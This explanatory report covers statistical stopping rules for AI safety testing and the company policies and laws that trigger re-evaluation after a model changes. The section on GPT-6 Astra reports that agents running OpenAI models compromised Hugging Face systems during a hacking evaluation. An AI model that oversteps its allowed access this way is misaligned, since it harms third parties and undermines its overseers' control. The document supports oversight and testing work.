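Testers need a separate bound for each important behavior. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of alignment question into one score, which fell by an insignificant 2.6 points after training on harmful advice. The score for questions about resources and power fell by about 18 points.

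A bound also applies only to the settings the testers used. At the 75% level, a company that tested Qwen with reasoning on could correctly report that Qwen's answers were nearly unchanged. But a customer who switched reasoning off would get a model that gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often.

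## Statistical rules for when to stop testing

Setting a margin in advance gives little protection if testers can choose when to stop. Suppose a company wants to reject any model that fails in 1% of uses, but lets testers repeat a 100-run test and pass the model as soon as one test has no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing on the first test (0.99^100), about a 75% chance of passing within three (1 − 0.63^3) and a 99% chance within ten.

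Larger batches reduce the problem but don't remove it. The same model has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. With three tries its chance of passing rises to 14%, and with ten tries to 40%.

Each new try can seem reasonable. The testers may blame a failure on a broken tool, or the developer may retrain the model slightly and ask for another batch. If the retraining didn't change the failure rate, the new batch is just another opportunity to pass by chance.

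Testers who keep all their data can still mislead themselves by stopping when the results look favorable, a practice called optional stopping. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when testers do this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the warning to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed the problem in research on extrasensory perception. In a 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. One team studying "power posing" tested people in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and 5, checking the effect along the way. Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion and recalled that the practice had seemed like a way to save money, a motive shared by AI testers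 who pay for every run.

Clinical trials provide a precedent for rules on when to stop testing. Researchers often look at interim results, because stopping early can spare patients a useless or harmful treatment. If they looked five times at even intervals and used the normal 5% threshold each time, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14% chance of producing a significant result. Trial designers therefore set stricter thresholds. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses a threshold of about 1.6% at each of five looks, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) say their stopping rules for AI generalize the bounds that trials use to declare a treatment effective or further testing futile.

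### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for quality control. It lets the tester check the results after every run. The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate p_0 and an unacceptable one p_1. The tester also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of rejecting a model whose failure rate is p_0, and β, the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is p_1.

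After n runs with k failures, the likelihood ratio shows how much better p_1 explains the results than p_0 does:

Λ = (p_1/p_0)^k · ((1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0))^(n − k)

Testing continues while Λ lies between a lower limit B and an upper limit A. The model passes when Λ falls to B and fails when Λ reaches A. The limits follow from the error rates:

1. Take every sequence of results that ends with Λ at or above A. Each is at least A times as probable under p_1 as under p_0. Adding them all up gives 1 − β ≥ Aα.
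2. Take every sequence that ends with Λ at or below B. Each is at most B times as probable under p_1 as under p_0, so β ≤ B(1 − α).
3. Rearranging gives A ≤ (1 − β)/α and B ≥ β/(1 − α). Wald's test uses these two values as the limits.

If both target error rates are 5%, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B is 1/19. Because Λ usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it, the actual error rates differ slightly from 5%, but neither can exceed 1/19, or about 5.3%.

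Let p_0 be 0.1% and p_1 be 1%. Each failure multiplies Λ by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With no failures, Λ falls to 1/19 after ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.944/0.00905 runs, which rounds up to 326. Offsetting one failure takes ln 10 / 0.00905, or about 254, additional clean runs.

| Failures so far | Clean runs needed to pass | Model is rejected if the latest failure comes by |
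|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | run 185 |
| 3 | 1,089 | run 440 |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of passing without a single failure, and its test takes a little over 400 runs on average. For a model with a 1% failure rate, the average is about 240. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 628 runs for either model and would allow up to two failures.

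Even with these savings, testing for very rare failures takes many runs. To distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in 100,000 with the same error rates, testers would need at least 327,000 runs without a failure.

A pass shows only that a rate of 0.1% explains the results much better than 1% does, and the true rate may be neither. If the true rate is about 0.39%, Λ has no tendency to drift up or down, and the model passes slightly more than half the time. A company that considers 0.39% unacceptable should therefore choose a lower p_1, which will require more runs.

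The error rates, like the rule of three, assume correct grading. If an AI judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% will appear to fail 0.6% of the time and will often be rejected. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares the failure rate measured by the judge with a threshold adjusted for the judge's errors.

### Bets against a hypothesis

Testers using Wald's method have to continue until they reach one of the limits. If the company runs out of time after 200 clean runs, it has no verdict. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid no matter when or why the testers stop.

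The usual explanation involves a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each run, against the hypothesis that the model fails at least 1% of the time. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 1% and unfavorable to the gambler if it is higher. The gambler can't borrow, so the money never falls below zero. If the money grows a lot, either the gambler was very lucky or the hypothesis is false.

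A suitable bet uses Wald's numbers. A clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure reduces it to a tenth. At a failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the gambler would end with more than $1 on average, and the odds would not be fair. Testers can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20.

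In this example, reaching $20 takes 332 clean runs, six more than in Wald's test. A fixed test of the same hypothesis would need 299. The extra 33 runs let the testers check the results as often as they like, and pause and resume testing. A model with a failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if they never stop testing. If they could instead repeat a 300-run test indefinitely, the model would almost certainly pass eventually.

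This protection holds only if the testers keep a single account, leave the losses from bad batches in it, and choose each bet before seeing the result. Ramdas and colleagues explain that testers can average several betting strategies if they choose the strategies and their weights beforehand. Picking the most successful strategy afterwards would bring back the original problem.

A rule that lets testers stop at any time can require many more than 33 runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives such a rule for certifying which answer a model gives most often. At the 5% error level, the rule requires at least 53 samples, even if every answer is the same. The paper's experiments were limited to 20 samples per question, so they used a shortcut that can stop after 9 but lacks the rule's guarantee.

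### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

Besides counting a known kind of failure, testers may want to know whether other kinds remain undiscovered. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. If 1,000 test sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 1.2%.

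*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to put an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid whenever testing stops. The researchers tried the method on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified the failures, and sorted those failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

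Even after that much testing, almost one session in ten could still surprise the testers. The method can use a cheaper judge, with testers checking only some of its labels. This reduced the number of checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound, like an average failure rate, ignores how serious each failure is.

### Audits that follow the evidence

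Red teams and other auditors often choose each test case based on earlier results so they can pursue anything suspicious. This is efficient, but as with automated red teaming, the share of test cases that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues work out what such an audit can establish.

The researchers consider groups of inputs, such as questions on one topic. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a share ε of all uses and on which the system's average score is below an acceptable level q. The audit tests two null hypotheses, which are assumptions that the testers try to disprove:

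- **The model's null:** no failure mode exists, so the system scores at least q on every group that makes up a share of ε or more.
- **The auditor's null:** the auditor's search will succeed. From some point within a budget of m cases, every group that the auditor selects scores below q.

Zhou and colleagues test two null hypotheses, the model's and the auditor's, by betting against each. They stop when either account reaches 1/α, which is $20 at the 5% level. Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this audit.

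Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets that the system answers only 55% of the selected questions correctly. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.45/0.15 = 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. Three wrong answers in a row turn $1 into $27, which is enough to reject the model's null hypothesis. If the auditor really has found a group with 55% accuracy, the auditor will need 10 to 15 questions on average to reject it.

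Such an audit can end early only if the model fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the auditor has used the full budget of m cases, a valid test's chance of correctly passing a model is no higher than its permitted chance of passing one by mistake. If an auditor with a budget of 40 cases has found nothing after 30, the 35th may still reveal a failure mode, and the first 30 results would look the same either way.

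Even a pass after the full budget shows only that this auditor's search did not settle on a failing group. An auditor who asked only easy questions would pass almost any model. In experiments with 448 graduate-level science questions, Zhou and colleagues simulated models that were weak in chemistry. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed these models, while an auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

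When the simulated model had no weakness, the auditors who adapted their search needed substantially more questions than the others to pass it. They concentrated on the groups where the model did worst, and it takes longer to show that the model does well enough on those groups. A quick pass may therefore indicate a weak auditor.

A second experiment used an AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% that the researchers required, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories of information. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which an average score would have hidden.

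Passing would certify the system if the auditor's strategy were "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor selects eventually score below q. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such an auditor, as the budget m grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true, so the system passes the audit exactly when it has no failure mode.

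Many strategies meet this condition, including random sampling combined with a statistical model that learns where scores are low. But the condition guarantees only that the auditor will succeed eventually, and a real audit has to end. The simulated audits stopped after at most 250 questions. The guarantee also excludes groups smaller than ε, which was 5% in the experiments. If people in crisis accounted for 1% of use, the guarantee would not cover them, however badly the model treated them.

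### The AI Security Institute's optstop

Testers who use optstop, which AISI released in August 2026, decide when an estimate is precise enough instead of choosing between two failure rates. In Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, the method starts from a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true score given the data and the starting assumptions. The tool calculates such intervals for each test item and for whole groups of items, such as one model's results on one benchmark. It stops testing on either of two rules:

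- **Precision:** the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.
- **Stabilization:** the interval has almost stopped getting narrower. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.

AISI's explanation of the stabilization rule, that "the data has nothing more to tell us", is too generous. The width of an interval normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a plot of width against the number of runs always flattens, even when the estimate is still rough. At a success rate of 50%, a simple 97% interval is about 10.8 points wide after 400 runs. Another 20 runs narrow it by only 0.3 points, but another 1,200 would halve it. A flat curve therefore shows that a much more precise estimate would take many more runs, but the current estimate may still be too imprecise for the testers' purposes.

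The stabilization rule has also had little testing. Pilditch tried it on artificial data with a tolerance 100 times looser than the default. With the default settings, the rule would not have stopped any of the nine evaluations in the main validation.

Those nine evaluations paired each of three types of scoring with low, medium and high scores on public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Each had about 2,000 planned runs, with 200 items repeated ten times each. The tool ran in "shadow mode", in which the evaluation continues to the end while the software records when it would have stopped it. Stopping then would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the final score by an average of 0.006 and at most 0.022.

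This is good evidence that optstop can save money when testers want an average score, but safety testers may care more about a single item. The evaluation with the largest saving would have stopped after 54 runs, each on a different item. If only one of the 200 items revealed a dangerous behavior, there would be a 73% chance that testers had not run that item before stopping.

Rare successes are a particular risk when the test measures a dangerous capability. If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points requires an actual interval narrower than 1 point. It also makes the stabilization rule five times as strict.

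The main validation never tested this safeguard because its lowest score, from GPT-3.5 Turbo on difficult math problems, was about 5% and did not reach the 1% threshold. Pilditch tested the safeguard in Appendix B.11 of the paper, on artificial pass-or-fail data with 2,000 runs per condition. In the hardest condition, the nominal success rate was 1% and the rate in the generated data was 0.65%.

| Caution factor | Runs before stopping | Estimated success rate |
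|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra caution) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (the default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Factors of 10 and 50 took 1,590 to 1,920 runs and improved accuracy only slightly. Without the fivefold factor, the estimate in this example was about four times too high, though for a dangerous capability an overestimate at least errs on the side of caution.

However, Pilditch raised the threshold for the experiment from the default 1% to 10% to make sure that the safeguard would switch on. Without extra caution, the estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, above the default threshold. If the tool relies on that estimate to decide whether the safeguard applies, the default settings would have let this evaluation stop early too. A test with the default threshold would show whether this happens.

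The safeguard also works only near 0%, not near 100%, because Pilditch reasons that rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do a task. They matter more in a refusal test, where a model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests still fails on 0.5% of them. Testers should therefore score the unwanted behavior as 1 and a refusal as 0. Even then, the software's group-level model for pass-or-fail scores can't represent a failure rate of one in 1,000, because it keeps its calculations stable by not letting any item's probability of scoring 1 fall below about 0.25%.

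Pilditch defends frequent checking by citing the Bayesian principle that conclusions depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. Ramdas and colleagues accept this when the starting assumptions are what the statistician believed beforehand, but warn that default assumptions can cause problems in hypothesis tests. The default in optstop is centered on a success rate of 50%. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A company that needs a firm limit on how often it wrongly passes a model should use Wald's test or an e-process to decide whether the model passes, and optstop to measure average performance.

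### Why the verdict covers only the system tested

These rules can all settle an estimate of a model's failure rate, but they can't show that the rate will stay the same. Wald's test calculates Λ by multiplying one factor for each run, and it assumes the same failure rate in every run. Suppose a model passes after 326 clean runs and the developer then updates it. Λ is still 1/19 whether the new version fails in 0.01% of uses or in half of them, because all the runs used the old version.

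Li and colleagues likewise argue that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one run to the next, trying to stop when the next run is safe would be "hopeless", because earlier runs would provide no information about later ones. Their method works because the chance of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as the list of known kinds grows. That holds only while the system and the way people use it stay the same. Pilditch also warns that drift in a model during an evaluation can invalidate the decision to stop.

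If testers know how the mix of inputs will shift, they can correct for it in advance by weighting each result with Li and colleagues' method. For example, if long tasks make up 5% of the test but will make up 25% of use, each failure on a long task counts five times. The method requires every future kind of input to appear in the test, and it doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes that auditors should continuously monitor deployed systems for violations of set limits. A monitor can also do this by betting against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Each failure multiplies its money by 10, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.991. The monitor starts with $1 and raises the alarm when it passes $20, which happens if there are two failures within the first 179 runs.

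A long period without failures makes this alarm slow. After 1,000 clean runs, the account holds about a hundredth of a cent, and even six failures in quick succession would only just trigger the alarm. Zhou et al. and Li et al. both avoid a similar problem by dividing the initial dollar among bets that start at different times. When the developer knows that it has changed the model, the new version simply gets a new account with $1 in it, regardless of the old account's balance.

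## When company policies and laws require new tests

A monitor can start a new account for a new version of a model only if someone has decided that the version counts as new. With every other kind of test, developers must also decide how much a model has to change before they reopen a finished evaluation. Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to regulate how developers make that decision.

### Testing the release version or leaving a buffer

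A developer can test the exact version it is about to release, or it can test an earlier version and require the result to fall below the danger level by a safety buffer, a margin that later gains are unlikely to exceed.

Testing the release version removes the need to guess how much a model's abilities will improve before release. It is also the only sensible way to test for behavior such as flattery or deception, which can get better or worse without any change in ability. However, the release version exists only shortly before launch, when delay is most expensive, and the next update makes the results out of date. Applying results from a near-final checkpoint saves time but gives up the main advantage of testing the release version.

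The slowest and most informative tests may be run on the fewest versions of a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, requires automated tests of every model it covers, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores count as warnings. OpenAI runs "deep dives", such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies, when an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, wants more evidence.

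A buffer gives testers more time, but the company has to know how large to make it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company with that buffer tests again whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, then just before the next test only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 is left to cover gains from better prompts, tools and agent software. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single one could exceed the remaining buffer several times over.

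Anthropic also had trouble measuring its buffer. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024, the company dropped the sixfold figure and called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It said the three-month schedule had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and removed the remaining compute and time intervals.

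Both companies now also use a simpler kind of margin. They treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a safety margin. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because ruling the threshold out had become difficult and subjective. This approach needs no forecast, but it covers only doubts about the version tested and doesn't allow for what people may add to the model later.

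### What reopens an evaluation at each company

The table shows the main triggers in the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
| Elapsed time | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Risk Report every three to six months |
| New capability | New frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Public model "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed |
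| New tool or scaffold | Significant new features, or integrations that materially increase risk | No separate trigger |
| Incident | Serious incident that undermines the earlier verdict | No separate trigger |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" capability level. The policy applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a level whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The condition is circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update has had an unexpected effect without testing it. A short test after every update would solve this problem, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may from time to time" run one.

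A footnote largely exempts a model from new tests if OpenAI fine-tuned it from a model below the High level. The exemption no longer covers versions fine-tuned from the company's leading models, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra Critical. But Critical is the highest level, so a rule that requires tests when a model gains new capability would rarely apply to a fine-tuned Astra's cybersecurity skills. The greater danger is that fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working, but this helps only if someone is looking for that evidence.

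The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, has broader triggers. OpenAI will reassess a model subject to EU law and update its report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training, new integrations or serious incidents. It also promises to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are re-evaluation triggers in the full sense because OpenAI names them before anything goes wrong. But it does not promise to publish them, so outsiders may be unable to tell when one has occurred.

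Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, relies more on a regular schedule. Each Risk Report covers all the company's public models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changes a model the day after the cutoff, publishes the report 30 days after the cutoff and publishes the next one six months later, about seven months will pass before a Risk Report covers the change.

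Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. An advantage of this comparison is that small updates Anthropic doesn't analyze leave the baseline unchanged, so their gains add up until the total is significant. However, the trigger for public models depends on capability alone, so a new version that is equally capable but more deceptive would not meet it. For models that only staff use, the trigger is a significant increase in risk from misalignment or automated research, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it identifies one.

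Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to a safety buffer. Version 2.0 set an "alert threshold" on early-warning tests to flag when a model might be approaching a dangerous level. Version 3, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment at a model's first external release and again after a meaningful jump in capability. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. The current version, 3.1, published in April as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes this addition but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

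The same is true of most triggers at all three companies. The firmest commitments are Anthropic's reporting schedule and OpenAI's six-month decision, though OpenAI can decide that no update is necessary. The other triggers use words such as "significant", "material" and "meaningful" without giving numerical thresholds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear, and company leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy.

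### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows a trigger working before release. In early August 2026, internal tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

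The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but continued work that did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

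OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the rating and partly to an incident during a hacking evaluation in the preceding weeks. Agents running other OpenAI models had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

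More testing then settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

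OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3, with restrictions on the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had acted on its doubts 25 days before it confirmed the rating. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker controls.

The case also exposes gaps in the policy. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on August 18, eleven days after finding that Astra might already have reached that level. The company therefore had to define adequate safeguards for a Critical model while it was developing one, and it then judged for itself that it had met that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had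 objected that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

Testing during development is also partly optional. The framework requires OpenAI to select a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Since the Astra episode, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has listed precautions for Astra and similar models, including an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The start of internal use is a better trigger than a forecast because everyone can recognize when it happens.

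### Legal duties after a model changes

Companies can rewrite their voluntary policies whenever they like. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current policy, that commitment is no longer unconditional.

California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" turn a commitment in that framework into a legal duty. But they don't make a vague commitment more specific, and a company that writes only that it "may" run a test has not promised to run one.

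Companies' strongest public commitments may also be harder to enforce than they look, because some are outside the documents the companies use to comply with California's SB 53. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its California framework, but the instruction to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents where SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently.

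SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. OpenAI's California framework does not make this clear, since its detailed rules for updating reports cover only models subject to EU law.

The European rules apply for more of a model's life. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, under which risk assessment "must be carried out continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". Later development by the same company "forms part of the same model’s lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by arguing that an update is too small to count as a new model.

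The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives more detailed rules. METR's draft translates them into commitments for an imaginary developer. The developer carries out a full assessment before release and after any material change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances. Propensities are what the model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools, permissions and circumstances allow it to do. The developer also reassesses its most capable models every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

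- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" for each risk the developer has identified.

OpenAI's version of the first exception mentions only capabilities. If a model became more deceptive or gained access to users' email but was no more capable, OpenAI could skip the six-month update, while METR's hypothetical developer could not. OpenAI's broader trigger might still apply, but only if someone noticed that the risk had materially increased.

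A developer using the exception for similarly safe models should base its judgment of similarity on an equivalence test, not on the lack of a significant difference. In METR's draft, the same judgment also removes the duty to give independent evaluators access to the model after release, so one mistaken comparison could eliminate two chances to catch the error.

METR's draft includes monitoring of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects after release. This provision is the most likely to detect a change in who uses a model, because the developer has to look at actual use as well as its own updates.

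New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Unlike incident reports, which help after a failure, an audit could reveal a neglected change before it causes harm, though perhaps not until a year after the change.

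### Four changes as a test of the rules

Suppose a developer lightly fine-tunes a released model on harmless customer-service conversations, rewrites its system prompt, and adds a tool that lets it act in users' online accounts. The model then becomes popular with teenagers. The table shows what each set of rules would probably require if each of these four changes happened separately.

| Rules | Light fine-tune | New system prompt | New agent tool | Surge of teenage users |
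|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New tests if capability rises unexpectedly | New tests if OpenAI considers the change significant | New tests if earlier reports no longer apply | Nothing |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Coverage in next Risk Report | Coverage in next Risk Report if safeguards change | Coverage in next Risk Report | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | New assessment if capability jumps | New assessment if capability jumps | New assessment if capability jumps | Nothing |
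| EU Code of Practice | New assessment if the change is material | New assessment if the change is material | New assessment if the change is material | Monitoring, and a new assessment if a large-scale risk rises |
| California, SB 53 | New report if the modification is substantial | Probably nothing | New report if the modification is substantial | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report of any critical incident | Report of any critical incident | Report of any critical incident | Report of any critical incident |
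| Illinois, SB 315 | Possible review in annual audit | Possible review in annual audit | Possible review in annual audit | Probably nothing |

None of the rules clearly requires an immediate new test after a light fine-tune. Most apply when a model becomes more capable or someone judges the change to be large, but fine-tuning can weaken refusals without making a model more capable, even when the training data is harmless. The rules cover even less when a customer does the fine-tuning. The passage on later development in the Commission's guidelines covers work "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider", which leaves out a customer who trains a copy for its own use.

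System prompts get even less attention. METR's draft comes closest to covering them, because a prompt is part of a model's configuration. But a developer has to recognize that a change is material, and a material change can look minor. One of the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 merely told it to match the tone of other posts. Anthropic's plan to run a broad set of evaluations on every prompt change in Claude Code would catch more, but it is an engineering practice for one product, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require it.

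Company policies and laws cover new agent tools best. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that ran on the model Astra. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about Dots to Astra's system card on September 29, less than four weeks after the model's release. Updating the card was the right response because the existing card covered Astra but not the product built on it. Because the appendix is dated, readers can also see that the original results came before Dots.

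The largest gap concerns teenage users, because the companies' policies address catastrophes and set very high thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to many teenagers in separate conversations, the total harm could be large without any one incident reaching either threshold.

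Developers test how their models treat younger users, but these rules don't specify when growth in that group requires a new evaluation. A company could set its own rule, such as running new tests whenever the estimated share of its users under 18 rises by half. Age estimates are imperfect, so it would also need to watch for indirect signs, such as more conversations about school.

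## Weighing more testing against delay

Every round of tests costs money and postpones a release. A company could always justify one more round, because no finite test rules out every failure. It needs a way to decide when another round is no longer worth the money and the delay.

A simple rule is to keep testing while the expected loss avoided by the next round exceeds the cost of that round. Let q be the chance that the model still has a serious fault, d the chance that the next round finds such a fault, L the loss avoided by finding it before release, and C the cost of the round. Testers continue while

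q · d · L > C

C covers the testers' bill and the cost of delay, which includes lost sales and whatever users lose by waiting for a better model.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new assistant has one serious fault. If the fault reaches users, harm and repairs will cost $200 million. Fixing it before release would cost $20 million, so finding it early saves $180 million. A week of tests has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The tests cost $1 million to run, and the delay costs the company and its users another $5 million.

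The first week is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × $180 million = $9 million, which is more than the $6 million it costs. If the testers find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. A second week would be worth only $4.7 million, so they stop. The last column of the table is for the case where the company will let people download the weights. The company can't withdraw them afterwards, so the avoidable loss is ten times as large.

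| Clean weeks so far | Chance of a fault | Value of next week, hosted model | Value of next week, downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | $9.0 million | $90.0 million |
| 1 | 5.3% | $4.7 million | $47.4 million |
| 2 | 2.7% | $2.4 million | $24.3 million |
| 3 | 1.4% | $1.2 million | $12.3 million |
| 4 | 0.7% | $0.6 million | $6.2 million |
| 5 | 0.3% | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |

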